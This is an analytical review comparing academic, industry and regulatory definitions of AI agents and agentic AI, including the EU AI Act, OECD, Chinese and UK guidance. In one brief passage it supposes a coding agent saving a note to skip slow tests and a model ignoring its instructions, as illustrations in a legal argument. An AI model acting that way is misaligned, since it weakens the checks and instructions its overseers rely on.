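Both teams say they are not defining "AI agent". *The AI Agent Index* notes that there is no accepted definition and that fields from cybernetics to philosophy have disputed the term for decades. It also mentions critics who think that calling software an "agent" makes it sound human, which could lead people to expect too much of it or rely on it too heavily. Casper's team preferred to stay out of that argument and document the systems. The first edition's *Further Details* page adds that the criteria aim to capture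 systems that could have significant impacts. Staufer and colleagues similarly chose elements of existing definitions that bear on a system's potential economic and scientific impact.

This is a reasonable position for a catalogue, because its criteria can identify the products that matter without being true of every agent. The first team also warned that the existence of an index should not suggest that the field lends itself to tidy classification.

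In practice, though, the criteria work as a definition for anyone who uses the results. The first edition found a public safety policy for 13 of its 67 systems (19%). In the second, 15 of 30 (50%) referred to a safety framework. The two measures are not identical, and the percentage could have risen a long way even if no developer had changed its behaviour, because the second edition has no academic projects and favours large companies, which are more likely to have such a policy. Some developers may have become more careful, but a reader who overlooks the change in criteria could easily conclude that agent developers in general had become much more careful within a year.

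## Minimum requirements combined with degrees

Both editions of the AI Agent Index had to turn matters of degree into a yes or a no. Some researchers use a few core features to decide whether a system is an agent, then grade it on further features to show how agentic it is. This approach can exclude a thermostat and still give two agents very different grades.

### Degrees without a minimum

Chan and colleagues gave an early graded account with their four characteristics, and OpenAI published another in December 2023. In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, Yonadav Shavit and colleagues define agenticness as the degree to which a system can "adaptably achieve complex goals in complex environments with limited direct supervision". Its components are goal complexity, environmental complexity, adaptability and independent execution.

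*Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2025) illustrates the components. An ordinary image classifier does one task, while a system with more complex goals could analyse a picture, edit it as the user asks and write a caption. An environment with the fixed rules of chess is less complex than one that covers the rules of any board game, and settings with several parties and outside tools are more complex still. Adaptability is the ability to respond to unexpected circumstances. Independent execution, which the paper calls autonomy, means carrying out a series of tasks with little or no human intervention.

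They draw the four components as the axes of a radar chart. A system's outline extends further along an axis the more it has of that component. Their example plots ChatGPT and UNet, a model that divides images into regions. Yet they write that ChatGPT alone would not count as agentic. A system with low scores could fall below a cut-off, but they don't give one.

Keeping the axes separate is useful because a single score for agenticness would hide differences in how they affect reliability. Flehmig and colleagues argue that environmental complexity and adaptability have the most effect on how reliably a system works after deployment, while autonomy may have no direct effect.

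Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*, also treat agency as a spectrum. Instead of writing another definition, they collected the factors that make a system more agentic according to existing ones, and found three clusters:

- **Environment and goals:** the system works across many tasks or over long periods, copes with unexpected changes, and pursues complex goals without instructions on how to reach them.
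- **User interface and supervision:** it takes instructions in ordinary language and needs little supervision.
- **System design:** it uses tools or planning, or lets a language model decide the order of the steps.

The third cluster describes how developers build a system, which can be a poor guide to what the system achieves. Kapoor and colleagues give some evidence of this in the same paper. They compared several elaborate agents with much simpler strategies on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. One simple strategy called the model up to five times if its code failed the example tests, with a little more randomness each time. It was about as accurate as the best agent. LATS, an agent that explores alternative paths while writing code, cost over 50 times as much as this strategy.

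LATS is the more agentic system by the standards of the third cluster, because the simple strategy is a fixed loop in ordinary code. The result comes from 2024 models on easy problems, and Kapoor and colleagues thought planning and reflection might help with harder ones. But if a definition bases degrees of agency on design patterns, a new architecture that gets the same results without them will score poorly.

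### Three requirements, then five dimensions

In *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, Brinnae Bent of Duke University adds three minimum requirements to the graded approach. A system must meet all three to count as an agent. It must change its environment in meaningful and persistent ways that others can observe or measure. It must plan and carry out multiple steps toward its objectives, and adapt its goals to the environment. It must also keep and update a representation of the environment's state that persists between interactions.

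A reviewer then places the system at one of three levels on each of five dimensions. Bent gives an example for every level. Lassiter and Bent later used the same five dimensions in their survey of metrics.

| Dimension | Threshold | Intermediate | Advanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental interaction | Factory arm that picks up specific parts | Delivery robot that steers around obstacles | Household robot that cooks and cleans |
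| Goal-directed behaviour | Stock system that reorganises a warehouse | Project assistant that weighs deadlines against workload | Teaching system that sets and revises learning goals |
| Temporal coherence | Smart home that remembers recent preferences | Assistant that keeps context across conversations | Research system that recalls failures from months ago |
| Learning and adaptation | Document classifier retrained in batches | Quality-control system that adjusts to new products | Traffic system that applies one district's lessons in another |
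| Autonomy | Trading system with preset fallbacks | Inspection drone that works around a broken sensor | Factory controller that devises responses to new failures |

Some systems in the table may not qualify as agents. Bent rules out basic classification systems because they only map inputs to outputs, so the document classifier may well fail the minimum requirements even though it illustrates a level of learning.

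In Bent's assessment, simple chatbots fail all three requirements because they have no meaningful effect on their environment, keep no persistent state and merely react. A language model with tools may qualify, depending on the details, and one product can qualify while another with a similar design does not.

Recommendation systems, which choose the films or products that a website shows to each visitor, are a borderline case. They may qualify as agentic if they keep a lasting record of each user, affect what users do and show clear goal-directed behaviour "in optimizing recommendations". Bent thinks that many only match statistical patterns and so do not qualify. The goal requirement is difficult to apply here because optimisation alone does not meet it, yet the evidence of a goal is that the system optimises something.

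### How the examples rank

Bent grades a standard robot vacuum cleaner, a personal assistant based on a language model, and the Smallville agents. The Smallville agents, from a 2023 experiment by Park and colleagues, are characters in a simulated town that use language models to plan their days and interact with one another.

| Dimension | Robot vacuum cleaner | Personal assistant | Smallville agents |
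|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental interaction | Threshold | Intermediate | Intermediate to advanced |
| Goal-directed behaviour | Threshold | Intermediate | Intermediate |
| Temporal coherence | Intermediate | Intermediate | Intermediate to advanced |
| Learning and adaptation | Cannot improve with experience | Threshold | Intermediate |
| Autonomy | Intermediate | Intermediate | Intermediate to advanced |

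The Smallville characters rank at least as high as the assistant on every dimension, even though the assistant makes real phone calls and travel plans and the characters can change only their sandbox. That ranking is reasonable for researchers who study how agents behave, but a regulator would probably want it reversed.

Bent allows abstract environments, even spaces of mathematical theorems, so that the definition will last. This makes the first requirement much easier to meet. It also makes the verdict on chatbots harder to explain. If a space of theorems can be an environment, a conversation presumably can be too, and a chatbot's replies stay in the transcript and affect what the user types next.

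The three systems are easy to rank, from the vacuum cleaner up to the Smallville agents, and a fourth, imaginary research system is advanced on every dimension. Most systems would be harder to compare. A coding agent in manual mode asks before each edit, so the vacuum cleaner might well score higher on autonomy but lower on environmental interaction. Neither would then be more agentic overall unless someone decided how to weight the dimensions.

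Five dimensions at three levels allow 3⁵, or 243, profiles. Suppose two systems have profiles drawn at random, with every level equally likely. On one dimension, the first system does at least as well as the second with probability 2/3, so it does so on all five with probability (2/3)⁵, or 0.13. The second system has the same chance, and identical profiles are the only overlap, so the probability that either system matches or beats the other throughout is

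2 × (2/3)⁵ − (1/3)⁵ = 0.26

About three pairs in four have no clear order. The true share is probably lower because, as Bent acknowledges, the dimensions tend to rise together in practice. Even so, "spectrum" is a misleading word for something with five dimensions.

### Whether an agent has to learn

Bent also rules out static expert systems, programs that apply prewritten rules in a narrow field, partly because they rely on predefined responses and do not learn or interact with their environment. But learning is not one of the three minimum requirements, and the vacuum cleaner counts as an agent even though it cannot improve with experience or develop new strategies.

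An expert system that only gives advice is still excluded, because it fails the requirement to alter its environment. The inconsistency matters for systems that do alter their environment. For example, a rule-based controller in a chemical plant might open and close valves, track the contents of each tank and plan a shutdown in several steps, but never learn. It seems to meet all three requirements, yet the reasoning about expert systems would exclude it.

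The difficulty arises partly because "adaptation" covers both changing course and improving over time. To meet the goal requirement, a system must do something like change course, as a vacuum cleaner does when it steers around a chair. The learning dimension mostly measures improvement over time.

*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) handles this better. It requires every agent to adapt, which it defines as changing behaviour when the relationship between actions and outcomes changes. Systems can meet this requirement to different degrees. They may adapt to their context, update the function that links situations to actions, or reason about how to update that function. Language models do the first when they adjust to a conversation without any change to their parameters, so the definition does not require permanent learning.

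Other definitions also disagree about learning. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency requires an agent to perceive inputs, maintain an internal state and act towards goals, but says only that it "may" plan and learn. CSIS found that some industry definitions require learning from feedback. Bent's simplest fix would be to drop learning from the case against expert systems and keep the other reasons. Making learning a fourth requirement for agents would exclude the vacuum cleaner and reopen the question of whether saved notes count as learning.

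The scale also needs a zero. Even the threshold level of learning involves some updating, which the vacuum cleaner does not do.

### Six properties in two steps

*What Is an Agent?* (Michael Bommarito, Jillian Bommarito and Daniel Martin Katz, 2025) proposes a stricter combination. According to the summary in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026), a system has minimal agency if it has a goal, perceives its environment and can act on it. To be an "agentic system", it must also work in repeated cycles of perception and action (iteration), change its behaviour in response to feedback (adaptation) and have a defined stopping condition (termination).

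This definition applies an all-required rule twice, first to goal, perception and action, and then to all six properties. Of the 64 possible profiles, 56 lack a goal, perception or action and are non-agentic. Seven have minimal agency, and only the profile with all six properties is an agentic system. Two systems with five properties each can be classified differently, which could not happen if the definition only counted properties. A system that lacks only perception is non-agentic, while one that lacks only iteration has minimal agency.

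The coding agent has all six features, including finishing, because its loop ends when the model writes a message without a tool call. A thermostat has a goal, perceives, acts and repeats the cycle, and it arguably responds to feedback when it switches the heating off in a warm room. The clearest reason it is not in the top class is that it never finishes.

TrustX ARC, published in July 2026, is a tool that organisations use to assess the risk of agents they have built. The user ticks which of the six properties an agent has, and the software reports its level of agency. The user also selects one of five levels of autonomy and scores the agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions of risk, such as reversibility and data sensitivity. The autonomy level and the scores determine whether the risk is low, medium or high and which controls the tool recommends.

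The six-property classification does not affect that result. This is sensible, since harm depends on more than agency, but it means the rest of the assessment works even if the classification is wrong. Liu and colleagues include the classification because organisations that misjudge whether a tool is agentic run into problems with compliance and efficiency later.

TrustX's checklist also relaxes the minimum requirements by allowing a property to be marked as inapplicable to a type of system. A knowledge assistant that only finds and summarises documents may not act on its environment, so it counts as minimally agentic with only a goal and perception. In the original model by Bommarito and co-authors, action is a core feature, so an assistant that does not act is not agentic.

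The framework for agentic AI does not apply the six properties to coding assistants, so it never formally classifies Claude Code, one of its own examples, as agentic or not. Users instead fill in a list of 20 capabilities, such as code translation and test generation. The list describes in detail what an assistant can produce, but no item covers whether it can act repeatedly without approval. Users also choose between four deployment models, from autocomplete to a system connected to live services, and this choice comes much closer to covering that ability.

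### A system that never stops

Termination is the oddest of the six properties, because older definitions tended to describe agents as running continuously. Bent quotes a 1999 textbook by Gerhard Weiss that describes an agent's interaction with its environment as usually "ongoing and non-terminating". Foster contrasts persistent agentic systems with batch jobs, which run and finish.

There is a case for including a stopping condition among the requirements. An assistant that keeps searching for flights after it has booked a trip has arguably misunderstood its goal. Such a condition also makes a system safer and cheaper to run. *How to Design an AI Agent* (2025), a chapter in a book by Bommarito and co-authors, lists termination conditions among the safety layers that professional use requires, along with procedures for passing a problem to a human.

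But although developers ought to add a safety layer to an agent, a system without one is no less an agent. Flehmig and colleagues describe a system that would watch sensor data for leaks while a ship takes on liquid hydrogen, alert an operator and start the ventilation. If such a system ran continuously at a port, it would have no task to complete, so under the six-property rule it could have only minimal agency, however well it planned and adapted. If it were set to stop at the end of each day, it would count as an agentic system, even though it would do the same things while running.

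TrustX's rubric gives the highest risk score for "continuous autonomous feedback loops", and its list of risk factors for coding assistants includes an autonomous workflow without bounds. A developer who removed a stopping condition could therefore raise a system's risk while lowering its level of agency. A safety rule that applied only to agentic systems could then wrongly exclude that system, much as it could if the definition required an agent to have guardrails.

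A looser reading avoids that result. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* defines a termination condition as predefined criteria that tell an agent to stop iterating, and its examples include running out of resources as well as completing the goal. If a spending limit or an off switch is enough, the leak detector passes, but so does almost everything else, including the thermostat. It would be better to record separately whether a system has a termination condition, what triggers it and whether the system can change it.

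### Differences of kind and differences of amount

In *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle reject the idea that a system can have more or less agency. They call scoring agency by degree "commensuration", a term from sociology for turning "qualities into quantities, difference into magnitude". Remembering a user's preferences and acting without approval are different things, and calling both "more agentic" implies that some amount of one equals some amount of the other.

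This objection is strong against a total or an average but weaker against Bent, who reports five levels without adding them up. TrustX does average its twelve risk scores, but Liu and colleagues guard against the problem by putting any system with a single 3 in the high-risk tier, whatever its other scores are. In their illustration, a decision-support system averages only 1.42 but is high risk because it handles regulated data.

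Even a precise-looking score depends on a judgement about what kind of action a system takes, so it can be wrong before anyone calculates an average. Liu and colleagues gave transaction agents, which carry out purchases and payments, a 1 for "action authority". Their rubric reserves that score for read-only or advisory systems and gives a 3 for full authority to execute transactions. A 3 would have moved these agents from medium to high risk.

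Osmond and Jego make a technical version of the same complaint, arguing that legal definitions treat autonomy as a scalar, a single quantity that goes up or down, when putting a model in a loop with tools changes the system's structure. On this view, a chatbot is a different kind of system from an agent, and placing it at the bottom of an autonomy scale obscures that. Yet systems that run in loops do differ by degree in some ways, such as how often they ask for approval. This may be the best argument for combining a minimum with degrees, since the minimum can mark the change in kind and the degrees can describe how systems that meet it vary.

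Timaite and Castelle would not accept that compromise, because they also deny that agency is a property of an individual system. They see it as something people attribute to one another and to machines, and they tie it to who has to answer for what happens. They compare a person walking, a person driving and a person behind the wheel of a self-driving car that a company designed. When the self-driving car crashes, people argue about who is answerable, and measuring the car's abilities would not settle that argument. They also cite a study in which some participants saw a chatbot as an agent and others did not.

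They examined six definitions from the 1990s and found an element of accountability only in Cristiano Castelfranchi's, which allowed for an agent to owe another a favour. They worry that talk of "increasing agency" will help companies shift blame onto their products. That is a good reason not to let a grade for agency decide who is liable, but it doesn't show that the grades are meaningless, because whether a coding agent can delete a file without approval is the same for every observer. A company also needs to know whether a law covers its product before releasing it, so it can't wait to see how people treat the product.

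### Adding a dimension later

Bent anticipates another objection, that new technologies might show forms of agency that the framework's five dimensions do not capture. Bent replies that the framework does not reduce agency to a yes or a no, and that researchers can add dimensions as they learn more.

The first part of the reply does not account for the three minimum requirements, which do give a yes-or-no answer. The second part holds for a system that already meets them. If agents began to copy themselves, for example, researchers could add a dimension for copying, but they would have to grade every earlier system on it. Comparisons would also get harder. With six dimensions, the chance that one of two random profiles scores at least as high as the other on every dimension drops from 26% to 17%.

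Adding a sixth dimension would not help a system that fails the minimum requirements, because reviewers would never grade it. A change in robotics around 1990 illustrates the problem. Timaite and Castelle recount how Rodney Brooks, dissatisfied with robots that needed carefully prepared surroundings, proposed mobile robots that could cope with a changing environment without symbolic reasoning, which he called autonomous agents. Such a robot might fail two of Bent's requirements, because it reacts instead of planning in several steps and keeps no lasting representation of its surroundings. A strict reviewer would exclude it, but a generous one could accept it, as Bent accepts the vacuum cleaner, whose multi-step strategies amount to finding its way around and recharging.

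## How the OECD and regulators define agentic AI

As an intergovernmental organisation, the OECD needs wording that many governments will accept, whereas an academic can choose a definition alone. The OECD began by comparing other people's definitions. Luis Aranda and Kasumi Sugimoto prepared its paper, *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations*, which was published in February 2026 after more than 190 experts attended a workshop on the subject.

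### Eighteen definitions and seven elements

The OECD's existing definition of an AI system covers machines that have an objective, whether stated or only implied, and use inference to turn their input into outputs capable of affecting a physical or virtual environment. It adds that such systems vary in autonomy and in how much they adapt after deployment. According to a summary by PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, Aranda and Sugimoto took seven elements from this definition and looked for each in 18 sources' definitions of AI agents.

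All 18 sources mention objectives and outputs, and the outputs are usually actions. Most mention autonomy. Adaptiveness, influence on the environment, and inference appear often but not in every source, and many sources only imply inference. Only four mention data and input.

The OECD's figures show how many definitions include each feature. They don't determine whether a particular system is agentic under a minimum-count rule, which depends on how many of the features that system has.

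A feature can be necessary even if few definitions mention it. No agent could do anything useful without input, though the OECD explains in its notes on AI systems that this can be as simple as a user's prompt. The European Commission reports "broad agreement" that an agent must be able to receive and process input. Only four of the 18 definitions mention input, but that is compatible with broad agreement if most authors thought it too obvious to include.

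Conversely, objectives and outputs got a perfect score, but every AI system has both under the OECD's own definition, so they can't distinguish a coding agent from a spam filter. This is partly because Aranda and Sugimoto compared agents with a template for AI systems in general, which has no separate columns for planning, memory or tool use.

A definition can also mention a feature without requiring it. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, for example, writes that an agent "may" learn. And features that are each common need not all appear in the same definition. If five features each appear in 14 of the 18 definitions, each is missing from four. Those 20 omissions are enough for every definition to lack at least one of the five, so a "consensus" definition that combined them could be one that none of the 18 sources had proposed.

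The 18 sources may not be independent. The OECD paper draws on Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook, and if several of the sources do too, their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

The paper also separates autonomy from agency. In PPC Land's summary, autonomy is the capacity to act without direct human involvement, while agency includes forming goals independently, reasoning over the long term and adapting strategy. A thermostat and a basic self-driving car have autonomy but lack agency. By that standard, a coding agent that only works on its user's goals may also lack agency. The OECD still counts it as an AI agent because the OECD's definition requires autonomy but not agency in this demanding sense.

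### Whether one agent is enough

The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, a summary on its policy website, defines AI agents and agentic AI separately. AI agents perceive and act on their environment "with a degree of autonomy", use tools as needed to achieve goals, and adapt to changing inputs and contexts. Agentic AI "generally refers to systems composed of multiple co-ordinated AI agents". These systems divide up tasks and pursue complex objectives over long periods, with little supervision and in less predictable environments.

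The European Data Protection Supervisor makes a similar distinction between AI agents and agentic AI, writing in a passage quoted by Darous that "agentic AI goes further by coordinating multiple agents". The European Commission is more cautious. It writes that people "sometimes" use "agentic AI" for systems with several agents, and that the relationship between the two terms is still evolving.

A coding agent that works on a fault overnight in automatic mode, changes forty files and restarts a company's server is an AI agent and not agentic AI, however capable it is. If the company adds a second agent to review the first one's changes, the pair could become agentic AI. That category sounds more serious, even though the risk has probably gone down because the reviewer may catch mistakes.

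Counting the agents in a system is also hard. In *Agentic AI: Deployment, Adoption and Impacts* (2026), Inria, the French computing research institute, lists typical roles, including planners, critics that look for errors, and components that manage memory, and calls them "specialized agents or modules". A developer can get both a planner and a critic by giving one model two different prompts. Whether that makes two agents or one agent with two modules depends on how the system is described, so a company could move its product from one category to the other by changing the description.

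Support for the distinction is weaker than it seems. Inria quotes four definitions of agentic AI, including the OECD's, and concludes that all of them emphasise collaboration between agents, but two don't mention it. One of these, by Laurence Devillers of Sorbonne University, describes a single entity that understands high-level objectives, draws up a list of actions and executes them. Inria itself lists coordination between agents as a characteristic of "more advanced configurations". According to Darous, the Spanish data protection authority, the AEPD, refers to "one or more agents". New Zealand's guidance for businesses also accepts a single system.

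Regulators have good reasons to single out groups of agents. Inria warns that behaviour can spread from one connected agent to another, and that it becomes harder to work out which agent caused a problem. Regulators who worry about this need a term for such groups, and "multi-agent system" has had that meaning for decades. Using it would leave "agentic" to describe what a system does instead of how many parts it has.

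### How the EU AI Act covers agents without naming them

The OECD's definitions bind nobody, but the EU's AI Act does, and agents fall under it although it has no separate category for them. Article 3(1) defines an AI system in nearly the same words as the OECD. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divide it into seven elements:

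1. a machine-based system
2. that operates with some level of autonomy
3. and may adapt after deployment,
4. has explicit or implicit objectives,
5. infers how to generate outputs from its input,
6. produces outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions,
7. and can thereby influence physical or virtual environments.

Adaptiveness is the only optional element. Under the Act, a system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", and the Commission takes "may" to mean that a system doesn't need to be able to learn in use. Read as a feature list, Article 3(1) has six required features and one optional one, so 2 of the 128 possible combinations qualify. However, the Commission warns against applying the definition "mechanically", and accepts that an element may be present during a system's development and absent during its use, or the other way round.

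The word "may" is important for agents because most run on models whose weights stay fixed after release. If adaptiveness were required, a company could argue that its coding agent was outside the Act because the agent did not learn from its users.

The Act requires an AI system to have some autonomy, but only a little. A system that needs a person to type every input still has "some degree of independence" if it produces an output that nobody specified exactly, so a chatbot without tools easily meets this requirement. The inference requirement excludes more systems, because the Act leaves out those that only execute rules written by people. A thermostat therefore cannot count as an agent, because it is not an AI system under the Act.

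The EU AI Act's definition of an AI system, in Article 3(1), covers much more than agents. The Commission's examples include spam filters, image classifiers and early expert systems for medical diagnosis, so the definition does not separate a coding agent from a spam filter. The Act distinguishes between systems later, when it imposes duties. Its ban on harmful manipulation depends on what a system does to people, and its requirements for high-risk systems depend largely on what people use the system for.

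*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) defends this arrangement. It argues that tool use, multi-step planning, interaction with an environment and adaptive execution make certain risks worse, but that existing rules already address those risks in principle. However, MLex's *EU Commission's preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question* reports that an early statement by Henna Virkkunen, the EU's digital chief, prompted questions about whether agents always qualify as AI systems under the Act. The European Commission now writes that an agent will "typically" contain a general-purpose model and count as a system, because it will usually have some form of interface. The word "typically" probably matters little in practice, because an agent needs software around its model to act, and it is hard to imagine a product with that software that would still be only a model.

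### A duty for agents in particular

In July 2026 the European Commission came closer to treating agents as a category. Article 50(1) of the Act, which has applied since 2 August, requires providers to make sure people know when they are interacting with an AI system. Under the *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a product must meet four conditions: it is an AI system, its provider intends it to interact, the interaction is direct, and the interaction is with people.

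None of these is a test of agency, but the guidelines discuss agents separately. An agent is covered if it can interact with the person instructing it, or with anyone else while doing a task such as making a booking or negotiating a contract. It must disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting. A provider that can't predict whether its agent will interact with people should design it to identify itself whenever such interaction is reasonably likely.

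In the examples, the obligation sensibly covers coding agents that interact directly with people but not tools that only complete a line of code. It also excludes calls between machines if nobody is meant to see the results.

The duty to name the person behind the system is harder to apply, because the guidelines impose it on "AI agents", a term the Commission acknowledges EU law doesn't define. If a shop lets a chatbot that answers questions about orders also issue refunds, the chatbot may become an agent and so may have to state whom it acts for. On the shop's own website that is obvious, so the uncertainty makes no difference. It matters more for an assistant that emails strangers to arrange meetings. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

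### Official definitions elsewhere

China has gone further than the EU in defining agents. On 8 May 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the National Development and Reform Commission, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issued guidelines to regulate agents and promote their development (Xinhua, *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents*, 2026). The guidelines define an agent, in a translation by the China newsletter Sinocism, as an intelligent system with "autonomous capabilities for perception, memory, decision-making, interaction, and execution".

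The definition joins its five features with "and", so a system must have all of them to qualify. A chatbot without tools does not qualify because it cannot execute actions, and a thermostat does not because it has no memory. A coding agent in automatic mode qualifies if its transcript or saved notes count as memory. In manual mode it is harder to classify, because it asks permission before executing anything and "autonomous" seems to apply to all five abilities.

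The most striking omission is a goal. All 18 of the OECD's sources mentioned objectives, yet three months later a highly consequential official definition left them out. The term "decision-making" may have been meant to imply a goal. Still, the omission shows that a feature can appear in every definition surveyed without being necessary. The definition doesn't mention learning either.

The wording of a definition could affect many products. *Chinese AI Agents Guidelines* (2026), a notice from the University of Hong Kong, counts 19 priority uses in the guidelines, in areas including energy, healthcare, the courts and banking.

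In Europe, national bodies have written much shorter definitions. The AEPD's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026) calls an AI agent an AI system that "uses language models to meet a goal". Taken literally, this includes a program that summarises documents, since producing a summary is a goal, but excludes an agent that learned to control a factory by trial and error without a language model. The guidance also lists "common characteristics" of agents, which Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance* reports as autonomy, perception, action, proactivity, planning and reasoning, and memory and adaptability. The word "common" leaves open how many of these a system needs to count as an agent.

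CIANum, a French advisory council on AI and digital policy, has a definition closer to a minimum count. According to Darous, it defines an AI agent as a program that uses AI models to make decisions *or* carry out actions. A program must therefore use AI models and do at least one of those two things. A medical program that only recommended treatments might qualify because it makes decisions, even if a doctor has to act on them.

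The UK's ICO defines an agent very broadly and agentic AI much more narrowly. The ICO, as quoted by Darous, describes an agent as software that can "carry out processes or tasks with varying levels of sophistication and autonomy". The payroll program that Franklin and Graesser set out to exclude would fit that description. For agentic AI, the ICO requires a foundation model connected to tools.

| Source and term | What it requires | Coding agent | Chatbot without tools | Thermostat |
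|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD: AI agent | Perceives and acts with some autonomy | Yes | Doubtful | Only on a literal reading |
| OECD: agentic AI | Several coordinated agents | Only as part of a group | No | No |
| EU AI Act: AI system | Six elements, including inference | Yes | Yes | No |
| China: agent | Five autonomous abilities | Yes, in automatic mode | No | No |
| AEPD: AI agent | Uses a language model to meet a goal | Yes | Probably | No |
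| CIANum: AI agent | Uses AI to decide or act | Yes | Possibly | No |
| ICO: agent | Carries out tasks | Yes | Yes | Probably |

In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a governance framework for agentic AI that lists features agents "usually" possess but doesn't say how many are required. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk management framework of January 2023 defines AI systems in general but, as Osmond and Jego point out, has no separate definition of agentic AI. At the end of March 2026, they knew of no widely adopted, binding definition in any major statute, regulation or treaty.

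### Four charges against legal definitions

Osmond and Jego examined eleven texts and compared them with the documentation of six developers, including Anthropic, Google Cloud, OpenAI and Microsoft. They sorted the mistakes they found into four categories.

| Category | Alleged mistake | One of their examples |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropomorphism | Describes software as if it thought like a person | Agents that "perceive, plan, reason, decide" (New South Wales) |
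| Architectural conflation | Treats the number of agents as the essence of agency | Agentic AI as a multi-agent system (European Commission report) |
| Levels-of-autonomy fallacy | Treats a change of structure as a change of amount | "Varying levels of autonomy" (EU AI Act) |
| Learning-and-memory myth | Mistakes stored text for learning | Agents that improve over time (New South Wales) |

The sample is weaker than the term "legal definitions" suggests. Of the eleven texts, only the EU AI Act is binding law. The others include two academics' working paper on AI that obeys treaties and a press release from the Bank of Singapore. To represent the Singaporean government, Osmond and Jego used a framework from 2020, although the government's framework on agentic AI had come out two months before their paper.

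Their complaint about conflation is the most convincing of the four, for the same reasons that apply to the OECD's distinction. The charge of anthropomorphism is harder to defend. Their own proposed definition has a system "autonomously perceiving context, planning, and executing multi-step actions" and "adapting its behaviour", so such words seem hard to avoid. They also criticise the ICO for describing systems as "mimicking some types of reasoning", although "mimicking" already suggests that the systems aren't really reasoning, which is most of their point.

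The disagreement with the ICO is partly substantive, though. The ICO fears that an agent's purposes could be too broad. Osmond and Jego answer that an agent's behaviour is "strictly bounded" by its prompt, its tool permissions and the code around it, so any excess is the developer's fault. But prompts, unlike permissions, don't set a hard limit. Osmond and Jego make this point themselves against the paper on treaties, when they dismiss instructions to a model as "merely advanced prompt engineering". If a model can ignore its instructions, it can use data it has access to for something nobody asked for, so the ICO is right to worry. Blaming the developer is also compatible with the ICO's view, since regulators impose duties on companies, not software.

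Osmond and Jego are right that most deployed models keep the same weights and that "memory" is usually text that the scaffold puts back into the prompt. They fear that lawmakers who think these systems learn continuously will demand fresh certification of a system that "has not changed at all". But an agent's notes can change what it does. If a coding agent saves a note telling it to skip the slow tests, an earlier safety check may no longer describe its behaviour. The Commission explains adaptiveness as a system giving different results for the same inputs, and an agent with new notes can do that with its weights unchanged. Osmond and Jego's summary of Article 3(1) also leaves out the word "may", which makes the AI Act look more committed to adaptiveness than it is.

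### Too broad and too narrow

Overall, they argue that the texts cover AI systems that pose no risks specific to agents but leave out the engineering decisions that make agents dangerous, such as which tools a developer connects to them.

The AI Act's definition of an AI system is too broad, as its coverage of spam filters shows. A regulator would probably reply that meeting the definition in Article 3(1) brings few duties by itself, and that most of the burden depends on later conditions. Excess breadth does more damage in a law that attaches its main duties directly to the definition.

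The second half confuses what a definition covers with what a law requires. If a coding agent is an AI system, its tools and permissions are part of that system, and the Act can regulate them. It may do so badly, but redefining "agentic AI" wouldn't fix that. The AEPD's definition deserves criticism more than most of the ones Osmond and Jego chose, because it includes a summariser and excludes an agent that doesn't use a language model.

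Osmond and Jego also make a more practical argument, that the Act has no clear place for a company that turns an existing model into an agent, because it splits duties between the "provider" who created the model and the "deployer" who uses it. Such a company might take a freely available model, put it in a loop and give it write access to a customer database. But the European Commission explains that a provider is whoever develops an AI *system* and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The company would therefore normally be the agent's provider, and also its deployer if it uses the agent in its own business. It remains unclear how to share the blame when a fault in the model combines with a mistake in the permissions.

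They also argue that an agent's individual steps are unforeseeable, which undermines a law built around a system's "intended purpose" and "reasonably foreseeable misuse". This argument assumes that people need more foresight than they do. A developer can easily foresee that a coding agent with write access to a database might delete it, even without being able to predict which command the agent will run.

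This critique has weak points, but *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) also concludes that the AI Act "faces significant obstacles" in dealing with agents, because the EU adopted it before agents were in widespread use. A definition can be broad enough to cover agents even if the duties attached to it suit older products.

### Whether autonomy is a matter of structure

Osmond and Jego's most interesting claim is still that autonomy has no levels, because the loop makes an agent a different kind of system from a chatbot.

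Suppose a developer limits how many times the scaffold may call the model. With a limit of one, the model can request a file but never receives its contents. With a limit of two, it can respond to the contents, which is a real change in what the system can do. Raising the limit from two to two hundred doesn't change the structure, but it gradually allows far more work between human checks.

A loop can also run with or without people in it. The OECD paper describes four levels of what it calls action autonomy, according to PPC Land:

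- **None:** the system recommends, and only the human decides whether to act.
- **Low:** it proposes an action and proceeds if a human approves.
- **Medium:** it acts unless a human stops it.
- **High:** it acts with no human involvement.

A coding agent in manual mode is at the low level when it edits files. In automatic mode, it is at the medium level if the user is watching and at the high level if the user is asleep. The loop is the same in all three cases. An official who wants to know whether anybody could have prevented a mistake needs to know the level, not just that the product contains a loop.

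Osmond and Jego also use levels. They warn that regulators who define agentic AI as "Level 4 or 5" systems will create a safe harbour for "Level 3 autonomous agents". Their own definition requires "minimal human intervention", which is a matter of degree.

Regulators also have a reason to keep a system's structure out of the law. The European Commission interprets the autonomy requirement in Article 3(1) as concerning how a system interacts with its environment, not its technique or model architecture. *AI Agents Under EU Law* adds that legislators chose such wording to avoid having to keep updating it. If they had written the loop used by today's agents into the Act, an agent that worked in some other way would fall outside it. The disadvantage is that a company can't use Article 3(1) to determine when its chatbot has become an agent, and the transparency guidelines now give companies a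 reason to find out.

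## Definitions that replace the list with one test

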